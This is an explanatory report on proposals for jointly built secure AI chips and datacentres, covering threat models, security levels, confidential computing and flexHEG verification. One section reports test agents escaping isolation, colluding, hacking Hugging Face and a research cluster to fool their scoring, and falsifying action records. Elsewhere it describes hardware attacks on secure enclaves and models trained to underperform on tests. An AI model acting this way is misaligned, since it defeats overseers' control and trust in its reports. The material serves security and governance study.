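# Joint design of secure AI chips and datacentres by an international project, and how misuse could be prevented

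## What is being proposed, and why would it start with chips and datacentres?

Several researchers have proposed that companies and countries build the most advanced AI together in one international project, instead of competing to build it separately. Such a project is often called a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory founded in 1954 to pool money and expertise on a scale that, as Chatham House notes, no single country could afford. In one version of the idea, the partners would first design and build highly secure computer chips and highly secure datacentres to hold them, and would combine their work on AI capabilities only later.

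No such project exists. European governments announced a joint AI laboratory in December 2026, but it was expected to start only in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. The idea exists mainly in a handful of essays and papers, some of them openly tentative, and proposals that share the name "CERN for AI" differ widely. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) lists several things a CERN for AI might do: supply computing power to any large research effort, work on public goods such as clean energy, or study how to keep AI systems under control. None of those aims requires a new kind of chip. The case for secure hardware comes from proposals to build the most powerful systems jointly, and it depends on how AI runs.

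### Chips, datacentres and weights

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these weights repeatedly as the model processes enormous amounts of data. Running the finished model means doing arithmetic with the weights on each new input. Both tasks consist mostly of multiplications and additions that can be done in parallel, and AI chips, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, specialise in this kind of work. One chip is far too slow to train a leading model, so developers connect many thousands of them in a datacentre, a building with its own large power supply, cooling and internal network.

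Developers measure computing power, or "compute", in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 10,000 times GPT-2's. The same paper projected that another 10,000-fold increase was possible by 2030, on a site with tens of millions of chips drawing 5 gigawatts, roughly the demand of a city of a million people.

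Chips are easier to control than model weights or the methods used to build models. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and can be copied onto a portable drive, and staff who change jobs take their knowledge of the methods with them. Chips are physical objects, only a few firms can make the best ones, and a building full of them is hard to hide. According to Belfield, each item whose export the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. Whoever controls where the chips go and what they will run therefore has a say in who can train and operate the largest models.

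Controlling chips and datacentres gives only limited influence over AI. Belfield assumes that progress will keep coming mainly from more compute, and accepts that much better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the case for starting there. Control over new chips also does little about the chips others already own, which can run stolen model weights.

### Keys, attestation and confidential computing

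Secure hardware relies on a few ideas from cryptography. One is encryption, which scrambles data using a secret number called a key. Anyone may hold the scrambled copy, but only someone with the key can unscramble it. Protecting terabytes of encrypted weights therefore comes down to guarding a key of perhaps 32 bytes.

Keys can also produce signatures, and for this they come in pairs. The private key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the message since.

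A chip keeps its private key in its root of trust, a small, protected part of the chip that ordinary software cannot read. When the chip starts up, the root of trust checks the first piece of software before letting it run. That software checks the next piece, and so on. The security of the whole chain therefore depends on the root of trust. An attacker who extracts the private key can sign anything as if they were the chip.

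The most important thing a chip signs is an attestation, a statement of what the chip is and what software it is running. To request one, a remote party sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, then signs the fingerprint and the random number together. The remote party checks the signature, confirms that the random number is the one it sent (which rules out a replayed old answer), and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved programs. A valid attestation identifies the software, but it cannot show that the software is harmless or that the chip's circuits match the published design.

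Confidential computing keeps data encrypted everywhere except inside a protected zone, often called a secure enclave, where the chip decrypts and processes them. The company that owns the machine and the engineer who administers it see only encrypted data. Together, these tools would let a model's owner store its weights encrypted, request an attestation from a remote chip, and release the key only if the attestation is correct. Belfield observed in 2024 that secure enclaves were common on ordinary chips and less common on the most advanced AI chips.

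### Brundage's four steps

The proposal that puts hardware first comes from *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, a December 2024 essay by Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI. He wanted a single civilian effort, starting with a few companies and countries and growing steadily, for two practical reasons. People who know how to make AI safe and secure are scattered across rival organisations, so the best security engineer in the world helps only one of them. And a project with a clear lead could afford to slow down when safety required it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives a fuller account of the alternative, in which a state that races may be overtaken, may provoke a war, or may win and then lose control of what it has built.

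The plan has four steps.

1. The partners design and build highly secure chips and datacentres.
2. They work together on AI safety, and agree on a plan for making AI more capable. Companies test one another's models for weaknesses, outside scientists study the most capable systems without receiving copies, and governments and the public help to decide how much risk is acceptable.
3. They carry out the plan and take AI well beyond human ability. Here the partners finally pool computing power, engineers and trade secrets to advance capabilities. Brundage considers this the most dangerous step.
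4. They distribute the results around the world, through remote access, weaker models in secure datacentres and, for some models, open release.

His shorthand is "5-4-5", meaning level 5 security for the weights, then level 4 safety, then level 5 capabilities. Level 5 security (SL5) is the top of a scale from the think tank RAND.

Step one has seven parts, and the first concerns the inside of the chip. Chipmakers face a trade-off between the cost of processors and their security. At the end of 2024, Brundage thought confidential computing was impractical for frontier AI because a full-sized model did not fit into the protected part of the chip. Many AI companies wanted that to change, but each had little bargaining power with Nvidia while demand for chips was so high. He therefore wanted governments to push for the change with incentives or legal requirements.

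Brundage also proposes joint research on other protections for the chip, namely location trackers, tamper-proof identity numbers and flexHEGs. FlexHEGs are proposed additions to AI chips that can prove or enforce claims about how the chips are used. He argues that Nvidia could profit from this research in the long run. An American firm dealing with a distrusted country could either rely on a signed promise and sell the chips or not sell them at all, and better security features would allow options in between.

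On datacentres, he complains that the world has "insecure big ones, and secure small ones". The biggest commercial sites lack an air gap (complete separation from outside networks) and very strict physical protection. He sees no gap in Nvidia's known revenue, and no item in defence budgets, big enough to conceal a giant secure government site, so he infers that these sites are much smaller. The partners would first research designs that combine size with security, then pool resources to build them. One arrangement he suggests is a joint venture in which companies share government-supplied power and physical security while each keeps its own chips. Rivals could accept this long before they were ready to share models.

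The three remaining parts concern people more than machines. Internal segmentation means dividing up knowledge of the training methods so that no single leaker or defector can take all of it. Brundage would only pilot this, because too much segmentation might make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project. In regular attack tests, skilled teams would try to break in at every level, from the chips upwards. The US National Security Agency might run these tests, though he admits that its presence could give the security services control of the project, or make it look as if they had control. Finally, he asks for an honest organisational culture in which everyone knows who has the power to change a model's behaviour, staff have good channels for whistleblowing, and leaders step down if an investigation shows that they must.

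Brundage does not want the whole project to be secret. Model weights must stay secret, because they are "just a list of numbers" and anyone who can read them can copy them. But the design of the chips and buildings should be open to outside criticism, which would improve it. A closed crash programme could also look to other countries like an attempt to race ahead of them.

### Why security would come first

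Secure hardware comes first because of the risk of theft. Brundage expects that if the partners began by pooling their methods and computing power, somebody would steal the capabilities they had just created, and the thief might be reckless. A stolen copy could not be recalled, and safety work would not protect it. *The AI Security Landscape*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that someone with access to a system can fairly easily remove many of its safety measures. Secure hardware would also make step two easier, because a company has more reason to let competitors and foreign scientists examine its best model if they cannot steal it.

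This is a good argument for putting security before pooling, but a weaker one for building the security jointly, since a rich company or state could try to harden its own sites alone. Brundage thinks they should urgently prepare to do so even if no joint project starts. The case for working together rests on his other points: scattered expertise, the weak bargaining position of individual buyers, and the savings from sharing power and physical security.

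The order also has a drawback, because AI development outside the project would continue while engineers worked on better chips. Brundage assumes this would be the case throughout steps one and two, so he would overlap the steps and start pilots and legal negotiations early. That helps, but new chip features need years of research and at least one new generation of hardware, so models that need this protection could easily arrive before it does.

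Brundage was "not totally sure" that this was the right plan, and thought the biggest obstacle was the lack of a detailed version. He was considering a new organisation to work on the details and on ways for sceptical outsiders to verify the safety of AI systems without weakening their security. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) records that he launched AVERI, an auditing body, in January 2026. Auditing addresses the verification part of that agenda but does not develop the plan for joint hardware any further.

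### Two rival designs

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) uses a different model, Intelsat, which was founded to establish and own the global satellite communications system (Forethought, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, 2025). It reasons that AGI, which Forethought defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people, will serve mainly commercial rather than scientific purposes, as satellites did. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, together with countries essential to the chip industry, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would share the cost and take profits in proportion to their investment. They would also need the project's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP. Existing AI companies would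 do the development under contract, but the project would own the models and other intellectual property. Half of the compute would be in the United States, which would hold just over half of the votes, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to shut-off switches. Forethought calls this work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

Belfield's paper, dated September 2024 and posted in July 2025, separates control of chips from the joint development of AI. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would deny advanced chips to states without certified regulation of frontier AI. It would begin with a register of chips, which could start with reports from only six companies, then add audits, and only then require security features on the chips themselves. Alongside this agreement, a US-led partnership of allies and companies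 would train the largest models. The allies would contribute money, chip manufacturing, talent and energy. The United States would host and guard the computing clusters, and would consult its partners but make the decisions. Belfield treats ownership largely as a matter of access and compares the arrangement to the F-35 fighter programme. The United States would come first, the allies would get less, and the companies would keep a chance to profit. Belfield compares this partnership with a private project and a purely national one, and ranks it first on five of seven desirable properties, second on security and last on feasibility.

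Brundage leaves ownership more open than either. He does not settle whether the project would be a government agency, a non-profit or something else, and he says he has not worked out who could commercialise its results.

The proposals disagree more sharply about timing. Forethought wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be, and ideally to start fairly soon, before staying ahead becomes too expensive to be politically possible. It accepts that this would speed up AI in exchange for more control over the later stages. Brundage would wait to pool capabilities until the foundations were in place. Belfield would add on-chip features only in the third phase of the chip agreement, because they take time to develop, and would rely on registers and inspections until then.

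Views also differ on whether China should take part. Belfield considers a joint American and Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable. Forethought would invite China to join, though not as a founder, and Brundage thinks the question cannot be put off for long. China's membership would change what the hardware has to do, because close allies can fall back on decades of sharing intelligence and military secrets when a technical check is imperfect, while the United States and China would have to rely far more on what each could verify for itself.

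## What would the project have to guarantee, and against whom?

If the project's members distrust one another, a secure datacentre must do more than protect against theft. Brundage uses "security" broadly, to cover theft, sabotage, leaks and unauthorised use, and one of his worst cases is an illicit takeover of the project by somebody who may already have privileged access. The guarantees the project needs therefore depend on who might attack it and how much access they start with.

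### The adversaries

States outside the project are the most capable attackers. They start without inside access, but they have intelligence services, knowledge of undisclosed software flaws and years of preparation. In *Security*, a talk on protecting datacentres and weights, Thiergart (2025) argues that they may want to steal the weights or the research methods behind them, or to sabotage a rival. Sabotage matters even against a country that has caught up, because once AI does much of the work of AI research, progress could accelerate so sharply that a delay of weeks decides who leads. The think tank IFP (Institute for Progress) describes a slower attack, in which a state hides a backdoor in a model during peacetime and uses it in a war.

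Criminal groups want something to sell or hold to ransom, and terrorists might want a model's help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They usually start with no access, but getting some can be easy. Experts who rated 44 methods of attack for *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) thought that even the weakest attackers could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and gullible staff.

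Employees already have passes, passwords and inside knowledge. Some might steal secrets for money or under threat, and others might leak them by accident. Thiergart mentions an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design. Research methods are especially hard to protect from insiders, because a valuable idea may fit into a few lines of code or a conversation at a conference.

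Suppliers handle hardware and software before the project receives them, and a government may pressure even an honest supplier. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that almost any attacker can try to slip malicious code into the open-source software that AI developers use, while tampering with hardware takes physical access or connections in manufacturing.

A host state controls the land, the electricity, the police and the courts. It might want to copy the models, or to keep the computing power for itself in a crisis. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) includes armed break-ins and military takeovers among 38 methods of attack. The report mostly assumes a foreign thief working in secret, and warns that organisations are much harder to protect if their own country's intelligence services operate against domestic targets.

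Other members have staff inside the project and help design its equipment. They might want more than their agreed share, or leverage over their partners. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives the example of chips that need a licence to operate. If one bloc designed the licensing mechanism, it could deliberately leave a flaw in it and later use that flaw to restrict another bloc's chips.

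The project's leaders may be able to misuse it without breaking its security, because they can give orders to staff, decide who gets access and write the official account of what happened. A leader might use the best models for private or national advantage, or hide a failure from the members.

The last adversary is the AI itself. Models inside the datacentre may write code, run experiments and operate other software, so they start with access that an outside spy would spend years trying to get. Thiergart treats them as a new kind of insider. She thinks that nobody could contain a superintelligent system indefinitely, but that strong containment could give people time to find better solutions.

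### RAND's levels and the SL5 threat model

RAND's five security levels place these attackers on a single scale. After interviewing 32 experts, RAND described five sizes of attack operation and worked out the defences needed against each. Security level 1 (SL1) should stop the smallest operations, and SL5 should stop most of the largest.

| Level | Attackers | Time | Budget, up to | Starting position |
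|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
| SL2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Major infrastructure; only the insider has access |
| SL4 | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million | The resources of a state |
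| SL5 | 1,000 experts, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State resources, with access built up over decades |

The leading cyber powers can each mount an SL4 operation more than 100 times a year, and they reserve their largest operations for a handful of targets. A joint project to build the world's most capable AI would probably be one of those targets.

RAND is less confident about SL5, the highest security level, than about the other four. It says systems at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attacks each level is meant to stop, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the largest attacks. Some of the experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably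 take help from national security agencies. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 or approaching SL3.

RAND's original scale also considered only the theft, copying or imitation of model weights, and left sabotage and loss of service to others. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is broader. It is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, from a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It keeps RAND's largest attacker, with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion, but protects research methods, training data and model outputs as well as weights. Its objectives are confidentiality (nobody reads what they should not), integrity (nobody changes what they should not) and availability (systems work when needed).

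The draft concerns a company that is close to automating its own AI research. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, published by IST, which hosts the task force, AI developers on their present path will probably automate research before they reach SL5.

Even a finished SL5 standard would cover only part of what an international project needs, because it would help an organisation protect itself. In the draft, the organisation's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies that a building meets the rules. That may suit a company worried about foreign spies, but it would not reassure a member state worried about the people who appoint the security officer.

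### The Hugging Face break-in

Until recently, the case for treating AI systems as adversaries rested mostly on argument and laboratory tests. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It had set up the tests to stop the agents, separate copies of a model each working on its own task, from reaching the internet or one another, but they got round both restrictions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

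Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and they began looking for a general method to fool the automatic scoring. They broke into Hugging Face without being told to, mainly for clues about how the scoring worked. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task. METR also found falsified records of actions in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though every case it detected was a small trial.

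OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents then gained full administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters. They could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An internal team had already noticed the agents' unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, and a security alert on 27 June had led staff to the message board, but those on call decided that the test could continue.

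The OpenAI incident shows that a project could lose control of its machines even with no thief or hostile state involved. The isolation failed, some of the records were false, and the people who saw warnings did not understand them. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for these tests, and its network was nothing like an SL5 site, so the incident does not show that agents could escape from one. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing.

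The break-in also exposes a weakness in RAND's scale for attackers, which counts people, time and money. These are poor measures of AI agents, because a developer can start a thousand of them in an afternoon. The agents will not have a state's spies or decades of preparation, but they start inside the systems being protected. The draft SL5 standard, written four months before the attack, classes AI systems as an insider threat but contains no measures specific to them. For now it relies on defences against states, which overlap largely with those needed against AI systems.

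### Five guarantees that someone could test

A promise that the chips and datacentres are "secure" is too vague for this range of adversaries. The project can split it into five guarantees, each of which an attack team or an inspector could try to disprove.

1. **No copy of the weights can leave unnoticed.** Testers could take the role of a dishonest employee and try to smuggle out a dummy file as large as a real model. IFP wants American agencies to run exercises of this kind every quarter, with insider credentials, undisclosed software flaws and physical break-ins. The protection has to hold on every chip, because Aarne and Petrie think that one compromised device may be enough to extract a model. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and an attacker has a one-in-a-million chance of success on each, independently of the others. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is then 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000,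 or nearly 10%.

2. **Nobody can secretly alter a model or a chip.** A digital fingerprint of the weights, taken at the end of training, would reveal any later change. It would not reveal a harmful behaviour that somebody had introduced earlier through the training data, and Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues describe the reliable detection of such data as an open research problem. For hardware, testers could slip a few altered chips into a delivery and count how many the inspectors find.

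3. **Nobody can run unapproved work.** Testers would submit forbidden programs, and would also try to combine approved operations into a forbidden result, which current chips have no mechanism to prevent. The scale of the cheating matters here. Aarne and Petrie point out that secretly training a large model would take many compromised chips, while a few would be enough for smaller violations, such as retraining a finished model against the rules.

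4. **No single party can cut off the service.** The project could withdraw each member's keys, staff and supplies in turn and see whether the agreed work continues. If all the chips stand in one country, the project fails this test as soon as the host turns off the electricity.

5. **Outsiders can check all of this.** Engineers from any member state should be able to reach their own verdict without taking the operator's word for it.

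RAND's original security levels cover only the theft of model weights. The draft SL5 standard also covers secret changes, unapproved programs and loss of service, at least when the attacker is an outsider or a junior insider. Neither covers checks by partners who distrust each other, which the international project would have to work out itself.

### Is Brundage's criterion strong enough?

Brundage would count his first step as a success if the world had very high confidence that weights could not leave without "a highly visible series of decisions with many people involved".

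This is a sensible rule for authorised transfers. If officials from several countries must approve each one, neither a bribed engineer nor an ambitious director can send out a copy alone. But an attacker who breaks into a chip needs no approval. Security modules are devices built to guard cryptographic keys, and a hardware expert cited in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) said that security researchers had broken every one they got hold of. Since even SL5 offers only a plausible defence against the strongest states, the criterion would have to specify an attacker and an acceptable chance of failure.

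A visible removal can still be illegitimate, and it can still succeed. Everyone would notice soldiers carrying servers out of a datacentre, for example. OpenAI's staff saw several warning signs before the Hugging Face attack, but the attack still happened. Involving many people also helps little if they all answer to the same government or director. A stricter rule would state how many people must agree, require them to answer to different members, and impose a delay long enough for others to object.

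The larger gap is harm that doesn't require the weights to leave the building. A leader could use a model on site to plan cyberattacks. A competitor could train its own model on the outputs, which is one reason the draft SL5 standard protects them. Staff could take the research methods elsewhere. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better methods halved the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Stolen methods could therefore greatly reduce the hardware a rival needs.

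Brundage partly fills this gap with the broader aim that no participating organisation should be able to misuse the technology secretly. This is the aim that would restrain members and leaders, and it is much harder to test. An inspector can look for a missing copy of the weights, but has to know what the work on the chips is for to detect misuse.

### Where the guarantees conflict

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, observe that current methods of checking another country's AI work would require so much openness that they could expose national secrets and pass technology to rivals. An inspector trusted by all sides could look at everything and report only whether the rules had been kept, but the major powers would struggle to agree on one.

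Their alternative is to have the chips do part of the inspector's job. FlexHEGs would combine detailed records from many chips and release only a general claim, for example that a model took less than an agreed number of FLOP to train. This works best for things a chip can count, and is less useful for judging whether a model is dangerous, because a developer could train the model to do badly on the tests. Petrie and colleagues think it would be very difficult to rule this out while keeping the details of the training private.

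METR's investigation gives an idea of how this bargain works between people. OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and invited the investigators back twice when they needed more data. But it chose the dates they could examine, which excluded the later break-in to its own systems, and it could remove non-public information from their report. METR could say publicly whether any removal affected its conclusions. The investigators had only six days on site, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which ran on one of the models involved in the attack. OpenAI and METR were cooperating, and rival states would probably start with less goodwill.

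A shut-off switch makes the chips less dependable for the members who rely on them. In the flexHEG design, chips could stop working unless they received an approved update, perhaps every three months. If *k* of the project's *n* members must approve each update, any *n* − *k* + 1 members can stop the chips by refusing. The best choice of *k* depends on whether members are more worried about a few of them stopping the chips or a few of them keeping the chips running. With ten members and seven required approvals, four can shut everything down. With only three required approvals, it takes eight members to stop the chips, but three can keep them running against the wishes of the other seven.

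Petrie and colleagues also suggest that a leading developer could give another state irrevocable private use of a model, on chips that the other state controls. That might reassure a country afraid of falling behind, but nobody could then withdraw the model if it turned out to be dangerous.

Protection against theft can make sabotage easier. A flexHEG's secure enclosure would erase the chip's keys when it detected tampering, and might permanently disable the chip. Petrie and colleagues would keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely, but a saboteur inside the building could still set it off by drilling into the enclosure. RAND makes a similar tradeoff at SL5, where security comes well ahead of availability and staff could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to repair a critical fault.

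Stronger checks can also delay the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that when the same chip does the AI work and verifies it, a change to the security features may hold up the whole product. Separate verification hardware would avoid some of that delay, because engineers could improve it without redesigning the AI chip.

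## What would a secure AI chip contain, and how close are today's chips?

An AI chip sits in a server beside an ordinary processor, the CPU, which runs the operating system and supplies the AI chip with programs and data. In a normal server, anyone who controls the operating system can read the data the AI chip is processing, including a model's weights. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for chips that keep the weights secret even if an attacker has taken over the rest of the server, is tapping the cables between chips, or is attacking the chip itself. The weights need a different protection at each stage as they move through the system.

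### From storage into the chip and out again

The weights are stored encrypted on a disk, and the server must pass attestation before it receives the decryption key. In the design in Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, a separate program called a key broker holds the key. The broker forwards the attestations of the CPU and the AI chip to a checking service, which may consult the chipmaker's own checking service. If both attestations pass, the broker sends the key into the protected zone.

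This exchange works only if nobody can copy a chip's identity, so Thiergart and colleagues want the manufacturer to build the identity key into the hardware. Chips should also check one another's identity directly before exchanging data. Otherwise, an attacker who controlled the CPU could introduce an impostor and send it the weights.

Before decrypting anything, the chip must block the rest of the server from accessing its memory, and it can restore access only after encrypting the contents again. The chip must control this access itself, because if the CPU controlled it, an attacker who had taken over the CPU could unblock the memory.

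Large models also have to be split across chips. Nvidia's newest GPU, Rubin, has at most 288 gigabytes of memory, so a two-terabyte model with a trillion weights would fill seven chips. Those chips constantly exchange intermediate results over the links between them. Encryption hides this traffic from eavesdroppers, and an authentication tag computed with the same key lets the receiving chip detect altered messages.

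A malicious program running on the chip could copy the weights out of its memory, so the draft standard would let the chip run only code with a valid signature, from its firmware (the built-in software that operates the chip) down to individual mathematical routines. Signatures alone cannot stop someone from combining approved routines to extract data, but Thiergart and colleagues see two promising remedies. The chip could check that routines run in an approved sequence, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which users also don't have to trust the CPU. Or engineers could merge small routines into larger ones and verify those in advance, which needs no new features from the chipmaker but may make the software harder to write. The draft leaves open whether such methods are practical for everything researchers do with a model, including training it and studying its internal workings.

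The chip has to do its arithmetic on unencrypted numbers, which makes its computing cores an attractive target for physical attack. Tamper protection therefore has to cover the cores and the working memory as well as the root of trust. The chip encrypts the results before they leave, but encryption cannot reveal whether a model's answers have pieces of the weights hidden in them, so the datacentre has to limit how much data leaves.

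All these protections depend on the firmware, and the draft requires chips to accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. This stops a thief from installing their own firmware, but anyone who holds the manufacturer's signing key could replace the firmware and turn off the other protections. An AI company may be willing to trust Nvidia with that power, but the members of an international project would first have to agree on who should have it.

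### What chips on sale in 2026 can do

Nvidia's recent chips have some of these features. The table compares the draft's requirements with Blackwell, the generation that Thiergart and colleagues discuss, and with its successor, Vera Rubin, which Nvidia now lists as in full production.

| Requirement in the SL5 draft | Blackwell | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Identity key in hardware | Yes | Yes |
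| Memory closed to the rest of the server, under the AI chip's own control | Depends on the CPU | CPUs and GPUs share one protected zone |
| Encrypted links between chips | Up to eight GPUs | A whole rack of 72 GPUs |
| Signed code only | Signed firmware; checks on other code depend on the CPU | Attestation covers firmware, drivers and the running program |
| Tamper protection for the computing cores | No | Not among the features Nvidia describes |

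Blackwell's dependence on the CPU is the most serious of these gaps. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that confidential computing on these GPUs requires an Intel or AMD CPU with its own protected zone. The GPU encrypts everything that enters or leaves it, and it disables the debugging connections that engineers normally use to look inside. But the user's program starts in the CPU's protected zone, so an attacker who breaks into that zone can also get at what the program sends to the GPU.

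Blackwell's protected zones are also small. Hopper, the previous generation, did not encrypt data passing between GPUs. Blackwell does, but only within groups of up to eight. Nvidia's 72-GPU Blackwell racks use its Grace CPU, which does not support confidential computing. In *Inside the NVIDIA Vera Rubin Platform*, Nvidia describes a new rack that forms a single protected zone, with encrypted links between its 72 GPUs and their CPUs. Together, the GPUs have up to 20.7 terabytes of memory, about ten times what a trillion-weight model needs. For running a model, this largely answers Brundage's 2024 complaint that a full-sized model did not fit into the protected part of the chip.

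Training the largest models takes many racks, and the technology for securing them together is less settled. The programme of the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) lists an Nvidia talk on extending confidential computing to several machines, and on the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system. Users of Vera Rubin also have to trust its CPU, although that CPU now comes from Nvidia. The SL5 draft, by contrast, calls for an AI chip that can protect itself from the CPU.

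For partners who distrust one another, the difficulty of inspecting these systems may matter more than any missing feature. Vera Rubin's attestation can work without an internet connection, which suits an isolated datacentre, but it compares each component with reference values that Nvidia supplies. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an IBM Research study of Nvidia's confidential computing, calls the system proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. The researchers had to reconstruct its design before they could examine its security.

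Estimates of how much confidential computing slows AI chips vary widely. Nvidia tested a model with 397 billion weights on Blackwell Ultra and found that confidential computing reduced output by 1–7.5%, measured in tokens (word fragments) per second. Yin and Wang (2026), who work for a confidential computing company, reported losses of 13–27% in *The Serialized Bridge*. In their tests the GPU did its arithmetic at 99.8% of normal speed, and most of the loss came from moving data between the GPU and the CPU's protected zone. The project would need about 37% more chips to make up for a 27% loss (1 ÷ 0.73 ≈ 1.37), or about 8% more with Nvidia's worst result. Both studies measured how fast a finished model runs, so they do not show how much confidential computing would slow training.

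### Cheap attacks on confidential computing

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks on the CPU protections that Nvidia's GPUs rely on. All three require access to the inside of the server, but the equipment is cheap, whereas researchers had previously put the cost of comparable equipment at around $170,000.

The Battering RAM attack needs a device that costs about $50. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it let researchers read and change data meant to be secret on Intel machines, and plant backdoors in protected programs on AMD machines without raising suspicion. KU Leuven (2025), where some of the researchers work, said that the weakness was in the hardware design and could not easily be fixed. It also said that attackers could reach the servers through maintenance staff or government surveillance, and that the attack would leave no trace.

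The second attack, WireTap, steals attestation keys from older Intel servers, which lets an attacker forge those servers' attestations. eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* estimated that the tools cost roughly $1,000.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025) then attacked the newer generation of Intel and AMD servers. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, their equipment cost less than $1,000, and the keys they extracted also defeated Nvidia's attestation. They could run AI programs without protection while still passing the checks that protection was on. The attacker must also have compromised the operating system, as Schneier notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, but a dishonest datacentre operator already controls it.

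This failure would expose the weights at the first stage. A key broker that accepted a forged attestation would send the decryption key to an unprotected machine, so the thief would not have to break the encryption.

The chipmakers replied that their products were never meant to withstand such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix, because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position, and Arm gave a similar answer about Battering RAM. Two months before TEE.fail, Nertney and Mandakolathur had written in Nvidia's own documents that confidential computing should withstand "basic physical attacks", including devices attached to memory connections. But they left the protection of the server's main memory to the CPU makers, who exclude those attacks.

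The chipmakers' position is reasonable for a cloud company that guards its own building, but it does not suit an international project, where the host state or the operator may be the attacker. The project would have to add its own physical protection around either the building or the chip.

Two weaknesses reported in 2026 can be exploited without tampering with the hardware. SC Magazine UK reported that attestation can identify the right software without confirming which server the user is talking to, so a user could check a genuine server and then send secrets to a malicious one. Researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately, and an internet standards working group is trying to address it. University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics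 card vulnerability* (2026) reported that an attacker who shared a machine with a victim could steal cryptographic keys while they were in the graphics card's memory. The project could reduce that risk by never running two members' work on the same machine.

### What a flexHEG would add

Even a chip that met the whole SL5 draft would not show other members what its owner was doing with it. FlexHEGs address that problem. The most detailed FlexHEG design, in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), has a guarantee processor that checks the AI chip's work and a secure enclosure that protects both the processor and the chip. The guarantee processor and the enclosure are separate so that different parties can make them.

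The guarantee processor is a small computer next to, or inside, the AI chip. It reads information about the AI chip's work, checks it against the agreed rules and signs a certificate of the result, so the model and its data never have to leave the device. A separate processor is easier to audit than the AI chip because it can be small and simple, and its makers can publish the design without revealing the AI chip's trade secrets. The guarantee processor needs a reliable clock for rules with time limits and a source of random numbers. Ideally, it would also use signatures that a future quantum computer could not forge.

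Petrie and Aarne suggest that the guarantee processor should be able to double-check the work of one of the 192 main processing blocks in a Blackwell GPU. That would take about 0.5% of the GPU's computing power.

The guarantee processor could base its checks on several kinds of measurement. The AI chip's memory reveals the most about the model, and traffic between chips shows how they are sharing a large job. Power use is harder to falsify without altering the hardware, but it gives only indirect evidence about the computation. If the processor combined several measurements, someone trying to cheat would have to falsify all of them consistently.

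The processor then has to decide whether the work follows the rules, and Petrie and Aarne describe four ways to do so.

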